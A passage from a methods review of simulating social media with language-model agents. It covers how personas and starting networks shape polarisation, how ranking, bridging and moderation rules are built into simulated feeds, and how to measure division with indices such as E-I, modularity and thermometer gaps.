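Without fine-tuning, giving the model a user's past replies worked far better than giving it a biography, which led it to write almost five times too much. But a fine-tuned model given no information about the user scored nearly as well as one given all of it. Their embedding distances were also close, at 0.418 and 0.397. Most of the gain from fine-tuning therefore seems to come from learning what replies on X look like in general, and little from learning who is replying. This is worrying for a study of ranking rules, because a personalised feed depends on the differences between users.

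Average scores also hide cases where the prompted model matches the real user better than the fine-tuned one. When one person complained about a meeting that could have been an email, the real user replied "Story of my life". The prompted model sympathised too, but the fine-tuned model told the person to be grateful for having a job. In Luxembourgish, fine-tuning raised BLEU slightly, from 0.007 to 0.009, but the generated replies moved further from the real ones in meaning. In German, BLEU rose from 0.065 to 0.095, higher than in English, but the replies' similarity in meaning to the real ones barely changed. Comparing BLEU scores across languages or datasets is therefore unsafe.

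Fine-tuning is still the better choice when there is enough data, at least for small models. Larger models may need it less, but neither study tested one. It is still unclear whether a simulated user stays in character through a thread.

### Who follows whom at the start

The simplest starting network is random, with the same probability of a tie between every pair of users. It has no communities beyond those expected by chance, so any that appear later come from the simulation. Real networks have tight circles of friends and a few users with enormous followings. *LLMs Generate Structurally Realistic Social Networks But Overestimate Political Homophily* (Chang, Chaszczewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes two classical alternatives. Small-world networks have the circles of friends but an unrealistic spread of popularity. In preferential attachment, new users tend to connect to those who already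 have many ties, which produces the popular accounts but not the circles.

Researchers can also assign ties by similarity. In the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, each of the 500 users followed 30 others and was more likely to follow people with similar politics. The researchers wanted an "echo chamber" to compare with other feeds. This design is reasonable for studying tone, but it cannot show that a feed causes segregation, because the researchers built the segregation into the network.

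Copying a real network avoids having to invent the ties between users. In *Digital Twins for Opinion Dynamics*, Berjawi, Khatoun and colleagues (2026) reproduced a Twitter network tie by tie and built each simulated user from the matching account, including its style of persuasion, emotions, stubbornness and number of followers. On a scale from −1 to 1, the simulated opinions differed from the real ones by an average of 0.150 in discussions of COVID-19 and 0.121 in discussions of the 2020 US election. This was less than half the error of the best fixed-rule model they tried. However, they measured opinion by how positive or negative a user's posts were, and an angry post can still support a position. A copied network also contains the effects of the original platform's recommendations, which influenced who met whom.

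Larooij and Törnberg let the ties form during the run. A simulated user who reposts something sees the author's profile and decides whether to follow them. They measured how divided the network became with the E-I index, the number of ties between groups minus the number within groups, divided by their sum. After 10,000 steps with 500 users, the index averaged −0.84, so only about 8% of the ties between partisans crossed party lines. The credibility of this figure depends on how realistically a language model chooses whom to follow.

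Chang and colleagues wrote 50 personas that matched the US population's mix of gender, age, race, religion and party. They had a language model play one persona at a time and pick friends from a list of the others. One version gave the model only the list, and another also gave it the friendships formed so far. They generated 30 networks with each version and compared them with eight real friendship networks. The generated networks were closer to the real ones in density, clustering and several other structural features than those from any classical model.

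Politics was the exception. The researchers divided the number of cross-party ties by the number expected if people ignored party. A ratio of 1 means no political homophily (the tendency to form ties with people of similar politics), and lower ratios mean more of it. The ratio was 0.180 when the model saw only the list and 0.340 when it saw existing ties, compared with 0.528 in a study of real Twitter users. That study selected users who followed politicians. Such users are probably more partisan than most, so the true gap may be wider. These figures come from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was the most realistic of the six models in other respects. GPT-4o and the larger of two Llama models produced no cross-party ties at all.

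Links between politics and other traits could have explained part of this, for example if most Democrats in the sample shared a religion. Chang and colleagues shuffled the traits at random among the personas to remove such links, but political homophily remained by far the strongest. Politics appeared in the model's stated reasons for 86.7% of its choices and religion for 43.0%, though such explanations are not always reliable. Adding hobbies did not help, because the model generated partisan ones. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans. Homophily by race and religion, by contrast, seemed too weak.

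### Caricature, politeness and agreement

Cheng, Piccardi and Yang (2023) proposed an early test for caricature in simulated people. It checks whether the text differs from what the model would write without a persona, and whether it exaggerates the persona's traits at the expense of the topic. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports such exaggeration in simulated political users, and more of it for some political profiles than for others. Michailidis and colleagues point out that the simulated users in that study were based on real posts from X, and that more political context made them more extreme. Replacing a written persona with past posts may therefore not prevent exaggeration.

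Averages can hide this error. Michailidis and colleagues cite a study in which language models answered ANES feeling thermometers. The models' average answers resembled people's, but within subgroups their answers were more partisan than people's.

Simulated users can be either too polite or too rude, so a researcher cannot correct their tone by making them all a little ruder. Other work cited by Michailidis and colleagues finds that simulated users have a narrower emotional range than people, and safety training encourages courtesy. Yet *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* links attempts to reproduce a user's political leaning with more toxic language. In one example from Schwager and colleagues, a real user responds to a post about Skittles going "woke" by calling it pathetic, while the prompted model responds with an obscene insult.

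The evidence for a drift to consensus, such as the experiment by Yazici and colleagues, is stronger. *From Tokens To Agents* suggests that this may happen because models select frequent tokens more readily, which makes simulated answers converge on common options. Chang and colleagues likewise found less variation among their generated networks than among real ones. In a simulated population, the members of each party can therefore be too alike and the parties too far apart.

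### Which lines of the persona divide the network

Michailidis and colleagues tested how much of the segregation in such simulations comes from the persona. They kept Larooij and Törnberg's platform and deleted partisan statements from the personas in three steps: first the love and hate lines, then the line about party, and finally the line about the last vote. After all three deletions, the woman in the table would still be "slightly liberal" and care about health care and race relations.

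The researchers simulated users with GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Mistral Small 3.2. Each run had 500 users and 5,000 steps, except that GPT-5.4-mini runs had 200 users and 2,000 steps because the model was expensive. The researchers repeated every setting with 10 random seeds (starting values for the computer's random choices). At each step, a user read ten posts and could repost one, share a news headline with a comment, or do nothing. After reposting, the user saw the short public bio and follower count of the post's author and decided whether to follow them. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini with a feed that favours posts from the other party, but the pattern held for the other models and for a chronological feed.

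Before each run, the simulated users answered a questionnaire about both parties. The warmth gap in the table measures their affective polarisation in points on the feeling thermometer.

| Persona | Warmth gap | Good and bad traits | Cross-party ties after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 15 points wider than in the survey | Almost all good traits to own party, almost all bad ones to the other | Virtually none |
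| No love or hate lines | Matches the survey | No change | No change |
| Party line also removed | Narrower than in the survey | Less one-sided | Near 21.5% for Republicans, too few for Democrats |
| Vote line also removed | Narrower still | Less one-sided still | Near 21.5% for Democrats |
| Real Twitter networks | – | – | 21.5% of ties among US legislators; 33% of liberals and 20% of conservatives follow the other side |

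The network changed most when both the love and hate lines and the party line were removed, a statistically significant change (p < 0.05). Extreme partisans also lost some of their advantage in reposts. Deleting the same statements only from the public biographies had little effect, so the segregation came mainly from the users' own instructions rather than from what they could see about one another. The network's tendency to form tight circles of friends did not change significantly. In an earlier version, *The Challenge of Realistic Personas in Generative Agent-Based Modeling*, Michailidis and Santos (2026) had reported a trend towards tighter circles.

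Michailidis and colleagues favour an explanation based on salience, meaning how much a statement stands out and guides behaviour. Survey respondents have to take a position on every question, including those about things they hardly ever think about. A voter may detest the other party but rarely think about it. The persona turns that voter's answer into a permanent instruction, and a language model tends to write text that fits its instructions. Even the line "You never talk about politics" can make politics salient, because it puts the word in the prompt.

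To test this, they told half the users that they loved soccer and the other half that they hated it. As they removed the political lines, users divided more along soccer lines, though not steadily and never as strongly as they had over politics. This fits the idea that the remaining statements gain weight. But adding the soccer line did not reduce political polarisation at any stage, which it should have done if each added statement weakened the others. One sentence about soccer may be too little to have that effect. Or, as Chang and colleagues suspect, models may give party special weight because their training data contains so much online text about polarisation. A cleaner test would use surveys that record how much each answer matters to the respondent. Michailidis and colleagues suggest interviews for a similar reason, since interviewees talk about what matters to them.

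The persona that comes closest to 21.5% fails on other measures. Removing the love and hate lines gives the right warmth gap but almost no cross-party ties. Removing all three layers brings Democrats' ties near the benchmark but leaves the warmth gap too small. In the questionnaire, 46.0% of these Democrats and 22.4% of these Republicans said they would follow someone from the other party, against 33% and 20% in the Twitter study. The simulated Republicans were more reluctant than the Democrats, as in that study, but an experiment on Twitter found that both parties prefer their own side equally. A researcher can hit one target by deleting lines from the persona until the number fits, without making the simulated users any more like people.

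The benchmarks are also a poor match for the population. One network consists of elected politicians, and the other of people who followed politicians during the 2012 election. A simulation of ordinary voters should perhaps have more cross-party ties than either network, so matching 21.5% might be an error. Michailidis and colleagues use the figures only as outside reference points. They recommend comparing a simulation with several findings and reporting any it fails to reproduce. They ask researchers to publish the exact persona text and the thresholds behind it, and to test other wordings.

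Larooij and Törnberg concluded from their simulation that segregation may be built into the architecture of social media. The deletions weaken that argument, because they greatly changed the amount of segregation without changing the architecture. Comparing ranking rules with the same personas is safer, but it can still mislead. If the personas form almost no cross-party ties regardless of what appears in the feed, a ranking rule that would bring real people together may look useless.

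## Putting ranking and filtering rules into the simulated feed

After setting up the users and their starting ties, researchers must write the network rule r, the part of the formal model that turns everything users post into the list each user gets. Two studies that both use a "chronological feed" may differ in how many posts it holds, how long a post stays in circulation and how often users look at it, and any of these differences can change the result.

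### What the experimenter has to fix

Ready-made software covers most of the mechanics. *Y Social* (Rossetti, Stella and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated platform that activates a random share of its users each hour. The size of that share follows the daily rhythm of activity on Bluesky. OASIS, the simulator of X and Reddit, instead gives each user 24 probabilities of being active, one for each hour of the day, which Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *OASIS*, calculated from the past activity of real accounts. When they set every probability to 1, the simulated spread of posts matched the recorded spread less closely. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, used a simpler rule that gave each of his 100 users the same 40% chance of being active in any round.

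Feeds also vary in length, from 10 posts in Bin Tareaf's study to 40 in the one by Li and colleagues. A person may stop scrolling after five posts, but a language model usually receives the whole feed in its prompt, so a longer feed exposes it to more posts.

The list of permitted actions limits what users can express. OASIS offers 21, including following, muting, searching and doing nothing, while Bin Tareaf's users choose one of six. His list has no dislike button, so users can show disapproval only by replying, unfollowing or staying silent. In Y Social a user takes up to three actions per round, but the model is prompted to pick a word at random from the list of actions. Researchers can therefore probably learn little about the personas from the mix of posting and replying in such a run.

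The next step is to define the pool of posts that the feed can rank. In an example run by Rossetti and colleagues, posts stayed eligible for 36 hours, and users could also bring in stories from 600 news feeds. A shorter eligibility period makes an engagement ranking more like a newest-first ranking, because older popular posts drop out.

Finally, the simulation has to feed users' reactions back into the ranking. When each user's likes affect the next user's feed, as in the simulation by Törnberg and colleagues, posts that get early likes have a lasting advantage. To weaken this advantage, Y Social shortlists the top-ranked posts and picks one at random for the user to react to, so the order within the shortlist has no effect. In the example run, fewer than 20% of posts still got most of the recommendations, some of them tens of thousands each.

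### Five kinds of ranking rule

*Newest first* orders posts by the time their authors published them. It needs no data about the reader.

*Most engagement* orders posts by the reactions they have received. Törnberg and colleagues simply add likes and comments. For its version of Reddit, OASIS uses a "hot score" that Reddit has disclosed, which combines votes with time:

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) · (t − t₀) / 45,000

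Here u and d are the upvotes and downvotes, t is the time of posting in seconds, t₀ is a fixed date in 2005, and the sign is 1, 0 or −1. Because of the logarithm, having ten times as many net upvotes raises a post's score as much as being posted 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, later. A post with 100 net upvotes therefore ties with one that has 10 and is 12.5 hours younger. A post with more downvotes than upvotes gets a large negative score and ranks below everything else.

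That last property may have affected one of OASIS's results. Yang and colleagues gave some comments a single dislike at the start, and simulated users then rated them lower than people had in a similar experiment. The researchers attribute this to herd behaviour. But if the hot score ordered these comments, the dislike also pushed them down the feed, and they may have received fewer likes because fewer users saw them.

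*Personalised ranking* orders posts by how well they should suit the reader. For its version of X, OASIS converts each user's profile and recent activity into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and recommends posts whose numbers are similar. It also favours recent posts and authors with many followers. Bin Tareaf's formula is easier to inspect:

score = (w₁ · [1 − |x − y| / 6] + w₂ · [1 + βL + max(0, κ − age)]) · η

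The reader's opinion x and the author's opinion y run from −3 to 3, so the first bracket is 1 for people who agree and 0 for people at opposite extremes. L is the number of likes, and β and κ set how strongly likes and freshness affect the score. The factor η raises the score if the reader follows the author. Bin Tareaf set w₁ to 1 and w₂ to 0.5.

This formula uses opinions that users disclosed only to the experimenter, which no platform could access. It also builds in a preference for like-minded authors, which could itself produce the echo chambers under study. Bin Tareaf ran one variant that used the opinions in users' latest posts and another that left out the opinion term. Any study with a personalised feed needs a similar comparison.

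*Bridging* favours posts that people on opposing sides approve of. *Bridging Systems* (Ovadya and Thorburn, 2023) describes the aim as more mutual understanding and trust across divides, without requiring people to agree. Approval is only a proxy for that aim, since both sides may like a photo of a kitten without understanding each other any better.

*Demotion by a classifier* lowers a post's score when a program classifies it as, for example, toxic. In a simple version, a post with engagement score s and toxicity c between 0 and 1 gets the new score s(1 − c). The post stays in the feed and can still come first if s is large enough.

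### Three posts, and two meanings of bridging

Suppose it is noon in a town with equal numbers of left-wing and right-wing users. Three left-wing users have posted that morning. Post A calls the right-wing councillors crooks, post B proposes opening the school pool at weekends, and post C announces a speech by the left's candidate.

| | Post A | Post B | Post C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time of posting | 9:00 | 11:00 | 11:55 |
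| Likes from the left | 900 | 45 | 6 |
| Likes from the right | 100 | 40 | 1 |
| Comments | 400 | 10 | 1 |
| Newest first | 3rd | 2nd | 1st |
| Engagement (likes plus comments) | 1st (1,400) | 2nd (95) | 3rd (8) |
| Bridging by number of opponents' likes | 1st (100) | 2nd (40) | 3rd (1) |
| Bridging by the smaller side's share of likes | 3rd (10%) | 1st (47%) | 2nd (14%) |

Törnberg and colleagues used the counting version, which orders posts by the number of likes from the party opposing the author's. Here it gives the same order as engagement, because post A has reached so many people that it has more likes from opponents than post B, even though they make up a smaller share of its likes. Ranking first then brings post A more readers and more likes from opponents. Ordering by share instead puts post B first, since the share does not depend on the size of the audience. Demoting toxic posts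 would not have put post B first, because post A's engagement score, with a toxicity of 0.9, falls only to 140, still above post B's 95.

The share has its own weaknesses. A post with one like from each side gets a perfect 50%, so the rule needs a minimum number of likes. The share is also misleading when one side is larger. If 400 left-wing and 100 right-wing users see a post and 80% of each group like it, only 20% of the likes come from the right.

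In *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground*, Konya, Thorburn and colleagues (2025) avoid the second problem by calculating the approval rate within each group and ranking statements by the lowest rate. In the example above, both rates are 80%, so the score is also 80%. They used this rule to look for common ground between Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders. The rule is harder to use with many groups, because low approval in a single subgroup is enough to give a statement a low rank, and that low approval may be a wrong prediction from sparse votes.

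Both rules require the researcher to say in advance who belongs to which side. Community Notes, the feature through which X's users add context to posts, works out the sides from the votes:

v ≈ μ + iₚ + iₛ + fₚ · fₛ

Here v is person p's vote on note s, with 1 for approval and −1 for disapproval. μ is the general tendency to approve, and iₚ is that person's own tendency. fₚ and fₛ place the person and the note on a scale of disagreement, and iₛ is the approval of the note that this scale does not explain. If μ and iₚ are 0, and fₚ is 1 for left-wing voters and −1 for right-wing voters, then a note that only the left approves of fits fₛ = 1 and iₛ = 0, while a note that both sides approve of fits fₛ = 0 and iₛ = 1. The algorithm selects notes with a high iₛ. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's earlier title, reports survey evidence that this method is better than a rule without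 bridging at picking notes that people of different politics find helpful.

All these versions need votes, which a new post does not have. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026), an experiment on real feeds, instead used a language model to estimate how valuable the average Republican and the average Democrat would find a post. Posts about political or social issues had to score at least 3 for both. One of its rules replaced the posts that failed and mostly kept the order of the rest, so it was closer to filtering than to ranking.

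Platforms have used bridging too. According to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024), Meta added "diverse engagement" to its ranking of comments in 2021.

### Removing posts and limiting who sees them

A removal rule deletes a post for everyone, usually when a classifier's confidence passes a threshold. A visibility rule leaves the post up but restricts who sees it. For example, the first of the three feeds that Törnberg and colleagues compared showed posts only to the author's followers and ranked them by engagement. The second used the same ranking but drew on everyone's posts, and the third also drew on everyone's posts but ranked them by bridging. Differences between the first and second feeds therefore come from filtering and those between the second and third from ranking, while a comparison of the first and third mixes the two effects.

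Visibility can also depend on chance. *PolicySim* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) assigns each user a probability that each of their posts passes the filter. At 0.3, about three in ten of the user's posts get through.

Liu, Le and colleagues (2025), in *MOSAIC*, tested moderation on a network that started with 50 simulated users and could gain up to two more at each of 40 steps. About a tenth of the news posts were false. They compared four conditions:

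- no moderation
- community notes, which users wrote and rated
- an outside fact-checker, played by a language model, whose verdict removed a post if it was at least 90% confident that the post was false
- a hybrid of the two, with the removal threshold at 70%

They conclude that moderation reduced the spread of misinformation and raised engagement. Adding up their counts of likes, shares and comments supports the second claim better than the first:

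| Model behind the users | Moderation | Reactions to true posts | Reactions to false posts | False posts' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 346 | 12 | 3.4% |
| GPT-4o | Hybrid | 7,123 | 249 | 3.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | None | 6,460 | 149 | 2.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Hybrid | 13,389 | 395 | 2.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | None | 1,120 | 38 | 3.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Hybrid | 16,288 | 12 | 0.1% |

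The hybrid reduced reactions to false posts only with Claude. With the other two models, the number of these reactions rose and their share did not fall.

The rise in engagement probably has little to do with removing posts. When Claude played the users and the outside fact-checker worked alone, the fact-checker correctly identified none of the false posts, yet reactions to true posts rose from 1,120 to 13,508. Liu and colleagues suspect that simulated users hold back when they are unsure whether a post is true. Moderation also changed the users' instructions, for example by telling them to watch for false content, so the conditions differed in their prompts as well as their filters.

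False posts also drew fewer reactions than true ones even without moderation, whereas research on people has found that false news spreads faster. Liu and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the models less likely to pass on doubtful claims. A filter can then reduce the spread of false posts only a little further, so its effect on people could be larger.

The study also compared how 204 people and 204 matching simulated users reacted to the same 30 posts. The people gave an average of 5.7 likes and 3.2 comments per post, while the simulated users gave 3.6 likes and 5.1 comments. Neither difference was statistically significant, but with so few posts, this is only weak evidence that the two groups react alike.

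### Letting a program search for the rule

In PolicySim a learning program tries out recommendations, observes the reactions and adjusts. To encourage friendly contact between opponents, Huang and colleagues reward it after each recommendation:

reward = (|s₁ − s₂| / 2) · h · max(0, 1 − 4τ)

The author's stance s₁ and the reader's stance s₂ range from −1 to 1, h depends on the type of reaction, and τ is the reaction's toxicity. A perfectly polite reply between two people at opposite ends of the scale earns the full h. At a toxicity of 0.25, the reward drops to zero.

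In a simulated debate about anti-abortion legislation, the share of interactions between people with opposing stances rose from 0.04 to 0.56, and average toxicity fell from 0.056 to 0.039. A standard learning method called UCB raised the share to 0.50 but also raised toxicity to 0.063. In a second test, once 20% of users had started posting a false claim, the program adjusted each user's probability of passing the filter. The claim's final reach fell from 40% to 24%.

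In the first result, the average stance also moved from 0.01 to 0.38, towards support for the legislation, while the spread of stances hardly changed (0.47 before, 0.48 after). Huang and colleagues do not discuss this shift. A platform that adopted this rule to improve contact might also move public opinion in one direction. The program learns from simulated users, so it may exploit habits that real people do not share.

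Huang and colleagues also ran the debate with and without a recommender. Stances spread further apart with the recommender, which the researchers attribute to users seeing more of what they already believed.

### Language models as rankers

Researchers can also have a language model order the feed. Platforms have begun to do this too. Bluesky, for example, has launched a feed builder that runs on Anthropic's Claude. *Polarization by Default* (Pagan, Barrie and colleagues, 2026) tested which posts such rankers select. The study gave GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash random sets of 100 posts from X, Bluesky or Reddit and asked for the best ten. It used six prompts. Five set different goals, such as choosing informative or engaging posts, and the sixth said only "Rank these posts." Each combination of model, platform and prompt was run 100 times, so the models picked 54,000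 posts out of 540,000. The models saw no author names or like counts, and only the first 200 characters of longer posts.

A classifier scored each post's polarisation from 0 to 1. With no goal stated in the prompt, the selected posts scored 0.208 higher on average than the posts available. The difference was 0.231 with the prompt for controversial posts, 0.157 with the one for engaging posts, and 0.149 even with the one for informative posts.

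Toxicity depended much more on the goal. When asked for engaging posts, Claude and Gemini raised the average toxicity score by 0.138 and 0.120, and GPT-4o Mini raised it by 0.028. When asked for informative posts, all three models lowered it by 0.055 to 0.103.

On X, left-wing authors wrote 17.9% of the posts the models could choose from, and their share of the selected posts was about 9 percentage points higher. Right-wing authors wrote 43.4% of the available posts, and their share fell by about 4 points after selection. The prompt for popular posts almost eliminated the left's advantage. The models never saw who had written a post, so the difference must come from the text. The finding is based on only 279 authors, and two other language models guessed their politics.

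The preference for polarised posts may partly be a preference for news. On X, the prompt without a goal raised the share of posts about news and social concerns by 35 percentage points and cut the share about daily life by 24 points. That prompt was not fully neutral either. Like every version, it ended by asking for the most "relevant" posts, and news may seem more relevant than posts about daily life. Whatever the cause, a researcher who uses a language model as a neutral baseline may be comparing a new rule with a feed that already favours political conflict.

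### More posts, or different ones?

A new rule often changes how many posts users receive as well as which ones. Suppose that under two rules, 20% of the posts in each feed come from political opponents, and users reply to one in ten of those. If the first rule shows each user 10 posts and the second shows 30, users average 0.2 replies to opponents under the first and 0.6 under the second. The second rule appears to triple contact between opponents, though the mix of posts is the same.

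Changing a ranking or filtering rule can easily change how many posts users receive by accident. A feed limited to followed accounts has fewer posts when those accounts are quiet, and a removal rule shortens the feed unless other posts replace the ones removed. Yang and colleagues found that posts spread far less when they switched off the recommender in OASIS, but that may be only because users received fewer posts.

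Li and colleagues kept every feed at 40 posts by replacing posts with news items instead of adding them. They also gave several groups the same two news items per round, so they could change the items' position or apparent author without changing the amount of news. When feeds must differ in length, researchers can match the total number of exposures, as a study described in a later section does, or report reactions per exposure.

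### The top of the prompt

Language models may favour whatever comes first in their prompt, regardless of content. A ranking rule could then appear to work only because it puts certain posts where the model is most likely to react to them. Position clearly matters in simulated feeds. When Li and colleagues moved the same two news items to first and third place, reactions to news rose from 0.227 to 1.618 per round. Pagan and colleagues largely avoided the problem by drawing the 100 posts at random for each trial, so no type of post was consistently near the top.

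To test for this, researchers can let the rule choose the ten posts and then shuffle them before the simulated user reads them. Any effect that remains comes from which posts were chosen, not their order. An effect of order may still be real, since people also pay more attention to the top of a list. But if simulated users favour the top much more strongly than the people in the experiment by D'Ignazi and colleagues did, the simulation will exaggerate the effect of any ranking rule.

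## Measuring whether a population has split into communities

A simulation produces records of ties (who follows whom), exchanges (who replies to whom) and beliefs (what the simulated users think about an issue and about one another). A population can split on one of these but not the others.

Some simulations keep the ties between users fixed during a run, so a measure based only on ties cannot change, however far opinions move. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* compares two forms of recommendation in such a simulation. One adds ties before the run begins, and the other shows single posts to extra users who have no tie to the author. The study measures opinions instead of ties. After reading a post, a simulated user picks one of 11 verbal descriptions of a stance, and the program converts it to a number from −1 to 1.

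### Opinions

Simulation studies often measure opinion polarisation by the variance, the average squared distance from the mean opinion:

V = (1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here n is the number of users, xᵢ is the opinion of user i, and x̄ is the average opinion. A second measure is the mean distance from neutral:

D = (1/n) · Σ |xᵢ|

The table applies both to four invented populations.

| Population | Variance | Mean distance from neutral |
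|---|---|---|
| Opinions spread evenly from −1 to 1 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Two tight camps at −0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Everyone at 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Two tight camps at −1 and 1 | 1 | 1 |

Variance is higher for the even spread, which has no camps, than for the two camps at −0.5 and 0.5. If a ranking rule gathered an evenly spread population into those camps, the variance would fall by a quarter, and a researcher who looked only at variance would report that the rule had reduced polarisation. The mean distance from neutral is the same for the first three populations. It measures how extreme people are, but a society whose members all hold the same strong opinion is not polarised, as *A new measure of issue polarization using k-means clustering* (Young, Ackland and colleagues, 2026) points out.

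Young and colleagues propose a remedy for survey data. They use an algorithm called k-means to divide people into two groups whose members are as alike as possible. They then calculate how far apart the groups are (separation), how widely opinions vary inside each group (dispersion) and how equal the groups are in size. The separation is 1 for both the even spread and the camps at −0.5 and 0.5, but the average distance from the centre of one's own group is 0.25 for the even spread and 0 for the camps. When a simulation follows only one opinion per user, a plot of the final opinions would also show the difference. With several issues, such a plot is not enough, because it does not show whether the same people are on opposite sides each time.

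### Ties between known groups

The E-I index, which *Are we always in strife?* (2022), a study of Australian Twitter users, credits to Krackhardt and Stern, compares external ties (E), which link different groups, with internal ones (I):

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

If 8 of 100 ties cross between two groups, the index is (8 − 92)/100 = −0.84, which is the average Larooij and Törnberg found in their simulation. The index is −1 when no ties cross and 1 when all of them do.

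An index of 0 means that half the ties cross between groups, which is not the same as random mixing. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (Saxena, Kumar and Meena, 2025) names this as the index's main drawback, because the formula does not account for group sizes. If two groups make up shares f and 1 − f of the population and everyone has about the same number of ties, random mixing puts a share f² + (1 − f)² of the ties inside groups. For groups of 70% and 30%, that is 0.49 + 0.09 = 0.58. The remaining 0.42 cross, so the index is −0.16 even though nobody prefers their own group.

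One way to correct for this is the Coleman index, which *Explaining intersectional segregation in multi-attribute social networks* (2026) uses. When more ties fall inside groups than chance would produce, it is

C = (w − w*) / (1 − w*)

where w is the actual share of ties inside groups and w* is the share expected by chance. It is 0 under random mixing and 1 when no ties cross. The same 8 crossing ties out of 100 then give different results for different populations:

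| Group sizes | E-I index under random mixing | E-I index with 8 crossing ties | Coleman index with 8 crossing ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 0 | −0.84 | 0.84 |
| 70% and 30% | −0.16 | −0.84 | 0.81 |
| 90% and 10% | −0.64 | −0.84 | 0.56 |

If one group has more ties per user than the other, the chance share has to reflect that as well.

A single index for the whole network also hides differences between the groups. If there are 60 ties within the majority, 20 within the minority and 20 between them, the index is −0.60, but a quarter of the majority's ties cross to the other group, compared with half of the minority's. The index also leaves out users who have lost all their ties. This matters for results like those of Veider and colleagues, whose friend-of-a-friend rule left many users isolated, so studies should report the number of isolated users alongside the index.

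Defining the groups by current opinion instead of party creates further problems. When a user changes sides, their crossing ties become internal even though they haven't followed or unfollowed anyone. And if the whole population comes to agree, every tie is internal, just as it is after a complete split. Veider and colleagues therefore also report the balance of opinions, which is the number of users on one side minus the number on the other, divided by the total. It is 0 for an even split and 1 or −1 for full agreement.

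### Modularity

Modularity measures how far ties fall inside groups beyond what chance would produce. Newman and Girvan introduced it in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*:

Q = Σ (eᵢ − aᵢ²)

The sum runs over the groups, where eᵢ is the share of all ties that lie inside group i and aᵢ is the share of all tie ends that belong to its members (every tie has two ends). If two equal groups have 100 ties, with 46 inside each group and 8 between them, then eᵢ = 0.46 and aᵢ = 0.5 for both groups, and Q = 2 × (0.46 − 0.5²) = 0.42.

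Random mixing gives a modularity of 0 whatever the group sizes, which is an advantage over the E-I index. However, the maximum depends on the number of groups and their sizes. McDiarmid and Skerman (2025), in *Modularity and random graphs*, show that with k groups modularity cannot exceed 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten. Unequal groups lower the maximum further. If groups of 70% and 30% have no ties between them, Q is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42, the same as for the equal groups with 8 crossing ties. Modularity is therefore safe for comparing two ranking rules on the same population with the same groups, but not for comparing different populations.

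Assortativity, another common measure, is Q divided by its maximum for the given groups. It is 0.84 for the equal groups and 1 for the separated ones. *Are we always in strife?* reports it alongside the E-I index and treats 0 on either as a balance between internal and external ties. This is wrong for assortativity, where 0 means random mixing. In a randomly mixed population split into groups of 70% and 30%, assortativity is 0 while the E-I index is −0.16.

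### Groups fixed in advance and groups found by an algorithm

All these calculations require the researcher to know who belongs to which group. In many simulations the persona states the user's party, so the groups are set before any ties form and the researcher cannot choose them to fit the result. But a division along some other line then goes unnoticed. For example, the E-I index for parties may stay near 0 if Democrats and Republicans mix freely but people interested in politics lose their ties to people who are not. Michailidis and colleagues also leave out independents, because they count only ties within and between the two parties.

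With real people, the distance between the parties' average opinions can also grow through sorting, in which people switch to the party nearer their own views. Take four voters with opinions of −0.6, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. At first, the left party has the voters at −0.6 and 0.2, and the right party has the other two. The parties' averages are −0.2 and 0.2, so the distance is 0.4. If the two middle voters then switch parties, the averages become −0.4 and 0.4, and the distance doubles although no one has changed their mind. Young and colleagues use k-means partly to avoid this problem, which also arises in simulations that let users change party but not in those where party is fixed.

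Alternatively, an algorithm can search the network for the division with the highest modularity. This can reveal communities that nobody expected, but as Newman and Girvan warned, their algorithms always return some division, even for a random network. Salloum, Chen and Kivelä (2021) tested how much this matters in *Separating Polarization from Noise*. They used an algorithm to split each of 203 networks of Twitter users in two, and scored the divisions on eight measures, including the E-I index and modularity. Next, they shuffled the ties at random, and split and scored the networks again. The numbers of users and ties alone accounted for much of the original E-I index and modularity scores. One Finnish network scored 0.68 on a measure of how rarely a random walk along the ties reaches the other group, but its shuffled versions averaged 0.74.

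The researchers' remedy is to shuffle the network many times while keeping each user's number of ties, find the groups again each time, and subtract the shuffled networks' average score from the original network's score. They labelled most of the networks as polarised or not by reading the tweets, and took the remaining labels from an earlier study. Subtracting the shuffled score made the measures 38–220% better at predicting these labels, and mattered more than the choice of measure.

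The correction is especially important in simulations where users begin with few ties. According to McDiarmid and Skerman, the highest modularity an algorithm can find in a random network shrinks roughly with the square root of the average number of ties per user, so quadrupling the ties roughly halves the score. Modularity would therefore fall as users gained ties, even if they followed one another at random, and a researcher could mistake this for communities merging.

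The number of communities an algorithm finds is even less reliable than the score. McDiarmid and Skerman explain that the division with the highest modularity never splits a part of the network that is disconnected from the rest and has fewer than √(2m) ties, where m is the total number of ties. In a network with 5,000 ties, that limit is 100. Two circles of friends with 40 ties each, joined by one tie and disconnected from everyone else, would count as a single community. If that tie disappeared, they would count as two, though the network's modularity would change by less than 0.0004. Such an algorithm is a poor choice for counting small groups like those in Veider and colleagues' simulations.

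When comparing ranking rules, it is usually better to define the groups in advance and use a community-detection algorithm to check for divisions the researcher did not foresee.

### Warmth

The usual measure of affective polarisation is the thermometer gap:

gap = T(own) − T(other)

Researchers subtract a person's feeling-thermometer rating of the other party from their rating of their own, then average this gap over the members of each party. A voter who gives her own party 80 and the other 30 has a gap of 50. So does a voter who gives them 50 and 0, although he is colder towards both. If the first voter lowers her own party's rating to 60, her gap falls to 30 even though she likes the other party no better. The two ratings are therefore worth reporting separately.

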